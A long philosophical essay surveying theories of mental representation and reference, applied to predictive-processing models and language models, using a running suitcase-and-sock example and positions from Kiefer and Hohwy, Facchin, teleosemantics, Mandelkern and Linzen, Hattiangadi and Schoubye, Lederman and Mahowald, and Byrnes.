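To calculate L, the system needs only its current guess and the joint probabilities, which were 0.27 for an apple with a thud and 0.06 for a sock with a thud. With an even split between apple and sock, L is −1.37. Adjusting the guess can raise L, but never above −1.11, the logarithm of the marginal probability 0.33. L reaches that value only when the guess equals the exact posterior. The increase of 0.26 is the divergence between the even split and the posterior, which the system has removed.

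A divergence of zero means the host's guess fits the host's own generative model, but that model may be poor. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an external measure, KL(p(z|x) ‖ c(z)), where c is the actual distribution of causes in the environment. For the host, c could be the proportions of thudding suitcases that hold an apple or a sock. The table gives three cases.

| Host's probability for an apple | Exact posterior for an apple | Thudding suitcases that hold an apple | Internal measure | External measure |
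|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 30% | 0 | 0.58 |

In all three cases, the suitcase in the hall may hold a sock. The external measure does not reflect this, because it compares the model with how things usually are. Replacing c with the facts about this one suitcase, with 1 for a sock and 0 for an apple, would not help, because the formula would then give infinity for any posterior that assigned an apple a nonzero probability. Kiefer and Hohwy treat the choice of a false hypothesis as a separate kind of error, like marking one's position wrongly on an accurate map. They expect this error to be rare in a model that matches the environment well.

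Kiefer and Hohwy also considered a simpler measure, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983. It compares the inputs a network generates with those the environment produces. Kiefer and Hohwy rejected it because different causes can produce the same inputs, as the moving ball and the faulty sensor did, although they think this hardly ever happens in real cases.

On their view, some kinds of ignorance count as error. Suppose a model has a single value for "sock or apple" and predicts that the weights of such things follow one bell curve. Real weights would form two clusters, one for socks and one for apples. Even if everything in the suitcase is a sock or an apple, the model misrepresents the world as simpler than it is. The host does not make this mistake, because he has separate values for socks and apples and is only unsure which is right.

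To use the external measure, someone has to choose what to compare the model with, such as all suitcases, those in this town or those of this guest. The model's structure does not determine that choice. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise the general problem that a model could never be wrong if it represented only the possible world that fits it perfectly, so misrepresentation requires an independent standard. They add that this standard could come from a work of fiction instead of the actual world.

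### One structure, many things it fits

The numbers in the suitcase model would also fit a clinic. Suppose 60% of the patients have a cold, 30% have measles and 10% are healthy. A rash appears in 90% of measles cases, in 10% of colds and never in healthy people. A doctor who sees a rash then makes the same calculation as the host who hears a thud. Gładziejewski could reply that the host uses the model to deal with suitcases, not patients. But the structure is the same in both cases, so it would then be the use that settles what the model is about.

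Wiese approaches this using the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content. When a customer buys an apple and a pear for one euro each, the cash register enters a state for 1 twice and then a state for 2. These numbers are the states' mathematical content. The first state also stands for the price of the apple and the second for the price of the pear, which is their cognitive content. Two states with the same mathematical content can therefore differ in cognitive content. In the host's model, 0.82 is a mathematical content, and "there is probably an apple in that suitcase" is a cognitive one.

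Egan regards cognitive content as a gloss that researchers add, depending on what they want to explain. Wiese stays neutral on that, but argues that the mathematics at least limits which interpretations are possible. For example, nobody can correctly describe the register as a device that doubles the first price, even though that description fits the apple and the pear. A more detailed model leaves fewer interpretations open. If the host's model also included the contents moving with the suitcase and apples rotting within weeks, it would no longer fit the clinic.

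Wiese thinks that most current models in predictive processing are too general to tightly constrain cognitive content. Dolega similarly argues in *Moderate Predictive Processing* (2017) that the theory's constraints are too weak to determine what generative models represent.

More detail in the model would still not distinguish the suitcase in the hall from its twin in the duplicate region of the universe. A perfect street map has the same limitation, because its user also needs to know where she is on it. In Gładziejewski's example, someone using an accurate map of New York believes she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. She will get lost, but she cannot tell from getting lost whether the map is wrong or she has misjudged where she is.

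### Does anything in a network resemble the world?

Facchin argues that nobody has yet shown the resemblance that Gładziejewski's account needs. Gładziejewski's evidence was that one can draw a generative model as a graph, with a dot for each variable and an arrow for each dependence, and that the graph matches the causes it describes. But a graph is a mathematical object, so it cannot cause anything or guide anyone's actions. For the account to work, something physical, such as a pattern of firing neurons, must match the world. An ordinary computer can run a generative model using arbitrary symbols, which need not resemble anything. Facchin also points out that a physical object can encode something without sharing its structure, as his hard drive does with early drafts of his essay.

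He then considers neural networks. Training makes a network more accurate by changing the strengths of its connections, so if the network represents things by resembling them, the connections must be among the parts that match what is represented. But each connection usually helps to store information about many things at once. Suppose one dot on a map stood for both Leeds and Bristol. A line from that dot to London would be accurate if a railway joined London to either city, and a reader could not tell which railway the line showed.

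The belief-state experiments partly answer this question, because they showed that physical states of a network can match a structure and also affect what the network does. Facchin objects to proposals of this kind that a network is in only one state at a time, so a space of possible activations is another mathematical object. This objection seems too strict, because the mercury in a thermometer also has only one height at a time, yet its possible heights match the possible temperatures.

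However, the match in those experiments was with an observer's beliefs about a hidden process, not with the process itself. The match is evidence for Byrnes's claim about stored information, but not for resemblance to the hidden process.

Facchin also argues that Kiefer and Hohwy have given up the idea that resemblance determines content, without noticing. If a variable's role in inference determines its content, the variable would keep that content even if the whole model resembled nothing. Kiefer and Hohwy maintain that inferential role and resemblance go together, because inferences such as the one from rain to wet streets follow regularities in the world. Facchin replies that the resemblance is then a side effect of whatever determines the content. He concludes that the claim about generative models lacks support, not that it is false.

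### What a signal is for

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each developed in the 1980s, explains a state's content by what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and pass on the genes that build hearts. Learning can also create functions. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often, and the function of the habit is then to press the lever.

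On Millikan's account, a representation is a signal between a sender and a receiver that share a function. Suppose one part of a person's brain sends a signal when a suitcase looks heavy, and another part responds by tensing the arm. This helped in the past when suitcases really were heavy, which is why the brain still does it. The signal's content is that the suitcase is heavy, because that is the condition that explains the past success.

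This allows for error, because the signal keeps its content even when it is wrong, as when the host heaves at an empty suitcase and the suitcase flies upwards. It also works for signals as arbitrary as a code word, because the signal does not have to resemble anything.

The philosophers Pain and Mann combine the two approaches. They accept Gładziejewski's account of the models at each level of the brain and apply teleosemantics to the signals that pass between levels. In their view, a prediction passed down has a descriptive content, about how things are, and a directive content, about what the signal should help to bring about. An error signal passed up is about the prediction, because its content is how far the prediction was wrong. If the host expects a thud and hears nothing, the error signal is about the expected thud. They do not think that a single theory of content has to cover all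 of cognitive science.

Their account is ambiguous about what a prediction describes. When the rat is about to press the lever, they connect the prediction with both the input that the lower level will receive and the lever itself. They rely on Hohwy's argument that a system which reduces its prediction error over the long run will also carry more information about the world. But even if reducing error and carrying information go together, they are not necessarily the same, and a theory of content has to specify whether the prediction is about the input or the lever.

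### Tracking the contents or predicting the input

Predictive training compares a model's predictions only with its input. One could conclude that a latent variable's only function is to predict input. The host's variable would then be about future sights and sounds, not about anything in the suitcase. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies, but it also snaps at lead pellets. The function of the signal in its visual system could be to detect flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving.

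The best reply is that something can perform one function by performing another. Natural selection favours whatever increases the number of surviving offspring. The heart contributes to this by pumping blood, so pumping is also one of its functions. Similarly, a latent variable may improve predictions by tracking what is in the suitcase. If it helped during training because its value changed with what travellers had packed, a full explanation of the improvement has to include the contents.

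In favour of this reply for brains, Gładziejewski adds that organisms reduce prediction error because it helps them act and stay alive, not for its own sake. Someone who mistakes a tiger for a plush toy may not survive the error. A video model that only predicts has no such further function, so any argument that its variables track real objects must rely entirely on how those variables improved its predictions.

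The reply also requires that tracking the hidden object improved predictions during training. V-JEPA 2's encoder held information about the ball in the closed box that the model hardly used. If such information never improved the model's predictions during training, teleosemantics gives no reason to call it a representation of the ball, however well a probe can find it.

The removal tag in CodeLlama often made the model leave out a second pill along with the one removed, which raises the same problem as the frog. If objects in the training texts seldom shared a name, marking the object as removed and marking its name as removed would have improved predictions about equally, so training would not settle which one the tag was for. One could say that the tag misrepresents the second pill, or that it correctly marks the word "pill" and the rest of the network uses that mark wrongly.

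Even if training gives a variable the function of tracking contents, that function concerns suitcases in general, and the sock in the hall played no part in the training. A teleosemantic theory can pick out a particular object by appealing to what would make the present use of the variable succeed. If the host opens the suitcase in the hall, the prediction succeeds if it fits what is in that suitcase. So after the guest's sister has swapped the suitcases, the host's prediction would be about the apple, even though the beliefs behind it came from the suitcase with the sock. This approach works less well for a host who only wonders about the contents and never acts on the thought.

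### The accidental map and Swampman

In the exchange with Byrnes, cubefox argued that a map of London represents London because someone intended it to. The map's physical form is not enough, cubefox said, because an identical object could arise by an extremely unlikely accident, and that object would no more represent London than a splash of ink that looks like Jesus represents Jesus.

Byrnes answered with three marks of a clear case of representation:

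- The map has many features that correspond to features of London.
- It has them because the process that made the map tends to produce such matches, as the work of a careful mapmaker does.
- The map is useful for getting around London.

Byrnes counted predictive learning as a process of this kind, so a trained model can also be a clear case of representation. A map that matched London by accident would be useful there, but no such process would have made it. Byrnes called it an edge case and compared it to a virus, which has some features of life but not others. He saw no point in arguing about whether the map really represents London.

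The host's variable for the contents of the suitcase is a less clear case of representation than the host's model of socks. It comes from learning and helps with prediction, but few of its features correspond to the sock, since the host does not know the object's colour or even what kind of object it is.

None of Gładziejewski's four conditions concerns how a map came about. By his standard, the accidental map represents London once someone uses it to find their way around the city and can discover its mistakes. On a teleosemantic theory, the map would represent nothing when it first appears. It could acquire a function later, for example if a tourist office keeps it and prints copies because visitors find it useful.

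In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme accident. Lightning destroys him as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and goes on writing his philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman would mean nothing by his words and have no thoughts, because he had not learned the words in situations that could give them meaning.

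Teleosemantic theories usually also imply that Swampman's states have no content, since neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain. On Kiefer and Hohwy's account, Swampman's model should have the same content as Davidson's, because its parts have the same roles. However, they also hold that representation in fact needs real sources of sensory input to get started, so it is unclear what their account implies for a copy that has not yet had any input.

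Suppose Swampman comes to the hall, tilts the suitcase and hears a thud. He opens the lid and is surprised to find a sock. It is hard to describe his reaction without saying that he expected something else. A defender of teleosemantics can say that Swampman's states acquire functions as he learns, since Pain and Mann count reinforcement learning as a kind of selection. But that does not explain his first expectation, which he had before he learned anything.

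Suppose a program fills a file with random numbers, and by chance they match the weights of a trained video model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks. Under most teleosemantic theories, only the trained network would represent anything, while an internalist could say that both do. No experiment on their activations could settle this, because the disagreement is about whether a network's past matters to what it represents.

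Byrnes's second mark also fits a mapmaker better than a learning algorithm. A mapmaker who sets out to map London intends the map to be of London, even if another city has the same streets. A learning algorithm has no such intention and adjusts the model to whatever input it receives. If the resulting model is about one city and not the other, that must be because of where the input came from or how someone uses the model. For a language model, the input is mostly text by people who had often seen the things they wrote about.

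## Do a language model's words refer to things the model has never perceived?

The host has seen the suitcase but not the sock, and can think of the sock as whatever is inside the suitcase. A language model trained only on text has no such starting point, because it has never perceived a suitcase, a sock or anything else its words name. Yet it can write "The sock is in the suitcase" about a real sock. Most leading chatbots now accept images, but a text-only model is the clearest test of whether words can refer without perception.

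The words a model produces may refer to something even if its internal states do not. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare, although nothing inside the photocopier is about him. Conversely, a frog may have internal states about flies, but it produces no words. Claims about what a model's words refer to therefore need separate arguments from claims about what its activations represent.

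### Borrowing a name from other people

Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has just read that sentence in a very short article, texts it to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name leads back to Peano, through a chain of the kind Kripke described.

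A language model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. A common argument is that its words do not refer, because it receives only strings of symbols and a string's shape does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings also have a history of use, because people wrote them. Luke's word refers even though he does not know that history either.

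In the suitcase example, suppose the guest emails the host that Mortimer, the lucky sock, is in the suitcase, and a model summarises the email. On this view, "Mortimer" in the summary refers to the sock, even if the model wrongly treats Mortimer as an animal and recommends a bowl of water for him.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen on which he can read and write text, and he gradually learns to use it well. They expect most people to accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name. If so, words can refer to things their user has never perceived. But Izzy also has wishes, since one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" The example therefore does not show that a model has everything else that reference may require.

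Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and they do not claim to have settled it. They limit their argument to the model's words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

In Kripke's account, a name keeps its reference as it passes from one speaker to the next only if each speaker intends to use it for the same thing as the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when they call the aardvark by that name.

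This condition can't require Luke to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because then he would be referring to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen think the most it could require is an implicit intention to follow the community's usage. A small child can have that intention without being able to describe it. They leave open whether a model can have it too.

The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model can use a name to refer without intending to use it as others did. In a passage that Wheeler (2025) quotes in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Koch says that people keep a name's reference constant through this intention, whereas a model does so because developers design it to apply words as its training texts do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also don't require the intention. On their account, a system's name can refer to whatever is the main source of the information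 that the system received about it in training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of these proposals. In their main example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, but her sentence is still false because she meant the animal. They extend this to all words, arguing that any string of letters could mean different things in different languages and that only a speaker's attitudes settle which language it belongs to. On this view, if a model has no such attitudes, the word "bat" in its output refers to neither the animal nor the baseball bat.

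On their view, Sita need not consciously decide to mean the animal when she says "bat". She means it because her concept of the animal, not her concept of the sports equipment, leads her to say the word. They argue that a model has nothing comparable because it turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text is about the animal or the equipment. It also has one vector for "Muhammad". If the famous boxer were that vector's main source, then on Cappelen and Dever's account a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

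This objection describes only the first step of the computation, where a token has the same vector in every context. Attention then changes that vector to reflect the surrounding text. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a network can store what it has learned about different names in overlapping form and use the context to recover the relevant part. If the activations for "bat" differ between a story about caves and one about baseball, and that difference controls what the model writes next, the model has something close to Sita's two concepts.

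Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a second argument, which this does not answer. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they see no sign that anything in its vectors indicates that the vectors represent words, let alone bats. Even if this is right, it concerns what the model's internal states represent. It is a reason to doubt that the model's words refer only if words need internal states with such content in order to refer.

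In their view, a chatbot's answer is like the ants' trail. Readers treat it as if a competent English speaker had written it, and they can learn a lot by doing so.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees with Koch that a chatbot's names can refer but disagrees about why. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where their bank sends automatic messages for "Samuel". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The name refers to the right Samuel because of the form he once filled in and what people built the system to do.

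According to Wheeler, ChatGPT has no comparable link to the people named in its training data. Training uses their posts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. But the designers set out to build a system that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded. Its sentences can therefore be true or false, as a thermostat's display can be even though it has no intentions.

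Wheeler thinks that names in these sentences work roughly like descriptions. This seems to make a difference for a model that had read only the one false sentence about Peano. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the model's "Peano" refers to Peano, so the sentence is false. If the name instead means something like "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it refers to Gödel, so the sentence is true.

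Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's explanations of how it works, which are weak evidence because a chatbot mostly repeats published descriptions. The comparison with counting is also unfair to Koch, who needs only a process that preserves how people use words. Unlike a count of the word "and", a language model's output largely preserves this.

### How a new sentence could get its meaning from old ones

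In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism. If it is correct, any meaning in a model's text must derive from text that people wrote. Yet models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these could still have meaning by starting with simpler machines:

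1. A page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make the copy.
2. A program picks single words at random from human texts. Each name still refers, because it is a copy. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, since only luck put those words together.
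3. A program takes that sentence from a human text and replaces the name, which gives "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.
4. A language model copies words and reliably arranges them into text that an English speaker could understand. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Its new sentences get their meaning partly from the copied words and partly from this sensitivity to whether the training text is intelligible.

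Preserving grammar would not be enough in the last step, because a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base an objection on an imaginary language, English*, which has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. Training on English* texts would plausibly produce exactly the same model, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. However, a photocopier would also produce the same copy of a page whether it was written in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The copy of an English* page means what its author meant in English*. Their stronger point is that a photocopier reproduces whole sentences, while a model builds new ones using only statistical patterns.

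### A new name for a new object

Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, though the training data presumably never used it for him. Since the name might just be a substitute for "Robespierre", they also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts.

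Suppose a user asks a model to draw an open suitcase with two things in it and to name them. The model types a rectangle of dashes and bars with an asterisk and a letter O inside. It calls the asterisk Pim and the O Tolly, and writes, "Pim is to the left of Tolly." The sentence seems true of the picture. But this asterisk did not exist until the model typed it, so no earlier text can have used "Pim" for it.

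The difficulty here is explaining how the name became attached to the asterisk, not perception. The asterisk is part of the text that the model processes as it continues, so the model has a more direct link to it than to any sock.

If the model has no intentions, a bibliotechnist has to find some person whose intentions attach the name. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **People who rated answers during training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task.
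- **The designers.** Suppose one team builds a chatbot and another builds an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Pim" referred in the first model's output but not in the second's. This is also a problem for Wheeler.
- **The user.** A random generator could have produced the prompt by chance.
- **The reader.** Cappelen and Dever defend a version of this, on which the right interpretation is the one that gives the reader the most knowledge. But if a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, people could learn from it, and the noise would still not be an English word.

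These replies depend on the judgement that "Pim" would refer even in the altered cases. Someone who doesn't share that judgement can say that the name refers only when a person asked for it, or that it never refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who says that most of a model's text has meaning but its invented names do not refer.

They also offer a different solution, based on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation has to be accurate, cover a wide range of situations and be easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to fall fails this test because it predicts nothing useful. Suppose the user asks the model to swap Pim and Tolly, and the model redraws the picture with the asterisk on the right and describes it correctly. The hypothesis that the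 model intended "Pim" to name the asterisk easily predicts this, while calculating it from the network's weights would be unmanageable. An interpretationist can then say that the model named the asterisk much as parents name a baby. Interpretationism does not require the model to be conscious.

| View | Does "Pim" refer to the asterisk? |
|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The history of the name cannot settle it, because this is the first use |
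| Koch | A design that preserves existing uses does not explain a new one |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, but a reader can treat it as a name |
| Wheeler | Probably, as a description such as "the asterisk in the suitcase" |
| Bibliotechnism | Only if some person's intentions attach the name |
| Interpretationism | Yes, if an intention to name it explains the model's behaviour well |

### What the activations are about

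In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether any of a language model's internal states are about things outside the text. They say such a state must carry information about something in the world, though the link can be long and indirect. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information, as teleosemantics requires.

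They argue that text meets the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it thanks to what others have said and written.

For the second condition, they appeal mainly to the tuning that follows predictive training, when developers adjust a chatbot to give answers people prefer. One standard is accuracy, which depends on what the world is like. If tuning keeps an internal state because it helps produce accurate answers, that state acquires the function of tracking the relevant facts.

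More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone can be enough in limited domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found activations that encoded who held each square. When the researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that tuning is a fairly minor procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states are about anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is. They also accept that if a model trained only on prediction happened to end up with the same weights as a tuned model, some states would be about the world in the tuned model but not in the other.

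Cojocariu (2026) makes a stronger objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Teleosemantics is convincing for animals, whose internal states evolved to help them feed and flee, but a language model's link to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. If raters open the suitcase before they judge the answer "It holds a sock", the reward depends on whether there is a sock inside. If they reward whatever sounds plausible, training may select states that track what raters will believe. Such states differ from states that track socks only when raters are wrong, so training that never corrects the raters' mistakes gives no reason to say that the states' function is to track socks.

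Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people also depend on others for much of what they know. But in a 2026 blog post about their paper, they concede that a language model differs substantially from people because it depends completely on others' contact with the world. The objection leaves open the possibility that tuning can supply the right function, but it does mean that a stated aim of accuracy is not enough. Training must also have rewarded accurate answers that differed from what the raters expected.

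The same post suggests that a model's internal states might have "alien" contents that match no human concept. The word "sock" in the model's output could then refer to socks because of the word's history, even if the state that produced it tracked something else. CodeLlama's removal tag, which often suppressed the word "pill" for every box, may be a small example of this mismatch.

### Adding images or a body

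Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's representations to be about the world. They doubt that the representations in CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, are about the world, because its training rewards only correct matches. This seems too strict by their own standards. If tracking the board can acquire a function because it helps a model predict moves in Othello, then tracking whether a photograph contains a suitcase could acquire one because it helps CLIP find the right caption.

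Some other systems connect an image encoder to a trained language model whose weights stay fixed. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the images add nothing to the content that the language model's states already had. The same applies to SayCan, a robot that follows steps chosen by a language model, because nobody retrained the language model on the robot's successes and failures.

RT-2 and newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are trained differently, learning to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. If a robot were rewarded in training for fetching socks out of closed suitcases, an internal state that tracked the contents would help it succeed, and its success would depend partly on the sock itself. Cojocariu's objection about borrowed links would then be much weaker.

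### Meaning without reference

Internalists about meaning reject the assumption behind most of this debate that a word's meaning depends on a relation to things in the world. Many hold that it depends on the role the word's concept plays in a person's reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022, arguing that relations among a model's internal representations can give its words meaning without contact with what the words name.

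The idea works best for logical words. Someone willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B", arguably means *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of true and false, without meaning anything. In their view, following the pattern amounts to meaning *and* only if A and B already have content.

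For an internalist of this kind, "suitcase" in a model's output could have meaning because of its links to travel, clothes and handles. These links fit the suitcase in the hall and its distant twin equally well, so they don't determine which one the word refers to. The internalist could therefore agree that the model's words have meaning but deny that this gives them reference.

### What experiments could settle

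Some of these disagreements depend on how models work. Researchers can test whether activations distinguish the two kinds of bat, whether a model keeps using "Pim" correctly as the picture changes, and whether tuning favoured true answers over merely plausible ones. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew every weight and training text. Koch and Hattiangadi, for example, could still disagree about whether a design can take the place of an intention.

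Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models can intend to follow other people's usage. They say that a person who gives an aardvark the emperor Napoleon's name needs a second concept, which then explains how they use the name for the animal. Researchers could tell a model that the user's aardvark is called Napoleon, ask about the aardvark and the emperor in turn, and look for two separate representations. They could then swap the representations and check whether an answer about Waterloo becomes one about termites. A positive result would remove one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that intending anything requires consciousness.

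## Can representation be explained without first defining aboutness?

Byrnes would say that if no experiment can settle a disagreement, it is probably about the meaning of a word. In the exchange with cubefox, he argued that "aboutness" is like any other category, with clear cases, clear non-cases and many in between. We can give a good answer to whether chess is a sport by listing the ways in which it is and isn't like one, without defining "sport". Byrnes treats representation the same way. For example, some people picture their own awareness as a spirit floating in the room. On his account, their concept corresponds well to the behaviour of an algorithm in the brain, but the parts about a spirit and a location correspond to nothing. Once these correspondences have been described, he sees no further question about what the concept "really" represents.

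His best argument is that people can work out what predictive learning algorithms do without agreeing on what "represent" means, just as someone can be the world's leading expert on socks without a precise definition of a sock. He also told cubefox that the kind of theory cubefox was looking for does not exist. If they disagreed about whether an accidental map represents London, they could use a different word for each meaning and would then agree about everything else.

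According to cubefox, a definition can be vague and still be correct. A bachelor is an unmarried man, even though nobody can say exactly when a boy becomes a man. The hard cases for representation are more like Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, which are counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose the host sees what looks like the toe of a sock sticking out of the suitcase and concludes that there is a sock inside. It is actually the thumb of a glove, but there happens to be a sock underneath. The host's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would say that the host does not know. The host does not even partly know, so the definition gives the wrong answer. Similarly, cubefox argued that a random string of letters that happens to spell someone's name does not refer to that person, even partly.

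The suitcase is a counterexample of this kind to any theory that requires resemblance, because the host's thought is clearly about the contents. But Byrnes never offered resemblance as a definition. His three marks describe only the clear cases, and he counted Gettier cases as unclear. Philosophers have looked for a better definition of knowledge for over sixty years without agreeing on one. Byrnes could take that as a sign that the search isn't worth the effort, while cubefox could take it as a sign that the search is hard.

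### Three claims in one

To say that nobody needs a theory of aboutness could mean any of these:

- Researchers can explain how a system behaves towards unseen objects without a theory of reference.
- The mechanism inside the system settles what its states refer to.
- Once all the other facts are in, there is no further fact about reference to find.

Byrnes argued mainly for the first, and his remark that the theory does not exist comes close to the third.

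The evidence for the first claim is good. Tang and colleagues explained CodeLlama's errors about the two pills by finding a removal tag, without having to say what "pill" refers to. Similarly, someone who knows that the host gives an apple a probability of 0.82 can predict that the host will bet on an apple. To predict whether the host wins, one also needs to know which suitcase will be opened and what is in it, but neither is a fact about reference.

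The second claim is weak. A complete record of the host's brain is consistent with the host representing either the guest's suitcase or the sister's, and the numbers in the host's model could also describe a clinic. The causal route from the suitcase to the host could help determine what is represented, but part of that route lies outside the mechanism.

Even if researchers can explain everything the host does without mentioning reference, reference may still exist, so the third claim does not follow from the first. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, finds a gap in similar arguments. A lower-level explanation of behaviour often leaves open whether the system also has a mental capacity that consists in those lower-level facts. Similarly, a gas has a temperature even though physicists can explain its push on a piston by the collisions of its molecules.

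The failure of the second claim doesn't support the third either, because reference could depend on facts outside the system, such as Kripke's chains of speakers or the training history in teleosemantics.

Byrnes's suggestion of using two words is a better argument for the third claim. After the sister's swap, one could say that the host's thought is about the sock in one sense and about the apple in another, which seems to leave nothing out. The method works less well where people already agree. One could invent a sense in which a random string refers to the person whose name it spells, but almost nobody would accept it, and cubefox wants to know what people are agreeing about.

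| Argument | Behaviour can be explained without a theory of reference | The mechanism settles reference | There is no further fact about reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues traced CodeLlama's errors to a tag | Supports | No bearing | No bearing |
| One brain record fits two suitcases | No bearing | Counts against | No bearing |
| Two words remove the dispute about the swapped suitcase | No bearing | No bearing | Supports, for cases like this one |
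| People agree that a random string refers to nobody | No bearing | No bearing | Counts against, unless they agree only about how to use a word |

### Who put the label on the variable?

A critic could object that the whole explanation is circular. In the worked example, z was "the contents of the suitcase", which already specifies what the variable refers to. Probes raise the same problem. A researcher labels each training video "ball" or "no ball", and the probe learns to reproduce those labels, so when it later outputs "ball", the word comes from the researcher rather than the network.

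The usual reply is that labels such as "apple" are only shorthand. If we renamed z "variable 17" and called its values 1, 2 and 3, a thud would still make value 2 the most probable. The model would make the same predictions because the calculation does not depend on the names.

This is a good defence of the claim that we can explain behaviour without a theory of reference, but it does not support the claim that the mechanism determines what a variable refers to. Without the labels, nothing in the model connects variable 17 to a suitcase rather than to a patient with a rash, so anyone who labels the variable is assuming that connection.

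Another difficulty is how researchers find the variable. Mace and Roskies point out in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that brain signals do not come already sorted into representations. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with something they have chosen, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. As they refine that interpretation, they may change which activity they study, for example from single cells to whole circuits. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this work to be optional.

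Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe what the tissue does in purely causal terms, which is enough to support Byrnes's first claim. A researcher may need the word "ball" to find the right activations and can then describe what those activations do without it. But Mace and Roskies are right that an account of how science works would have to mention the word.

### Content that depends on an interpreter

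Frances Egan has the most developed version of a view like Byrnes's. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she denies that any special relation holds between a mental state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none. A theory of vision, for example, describes the function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which features of the environment normally go with which internal states. In her view, these facts are enough to explain why the mechanism works. She considers the claim that a state "represents an edge" an informal gloss, useful because it lets people sort the mechanism's responses into correct ones and mistakes.

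In the comments, a reader objected that a scientist must already interpret the states to decide which of the many correlations matter. Egan answered with the example of a frog that snaps at flies. A scientist may interpret the state in its visual system as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. She agreed that scientists start from a capacity they describe in terms of aboutness, such as catching prey, but denied that their explanation of it must use the same terms.

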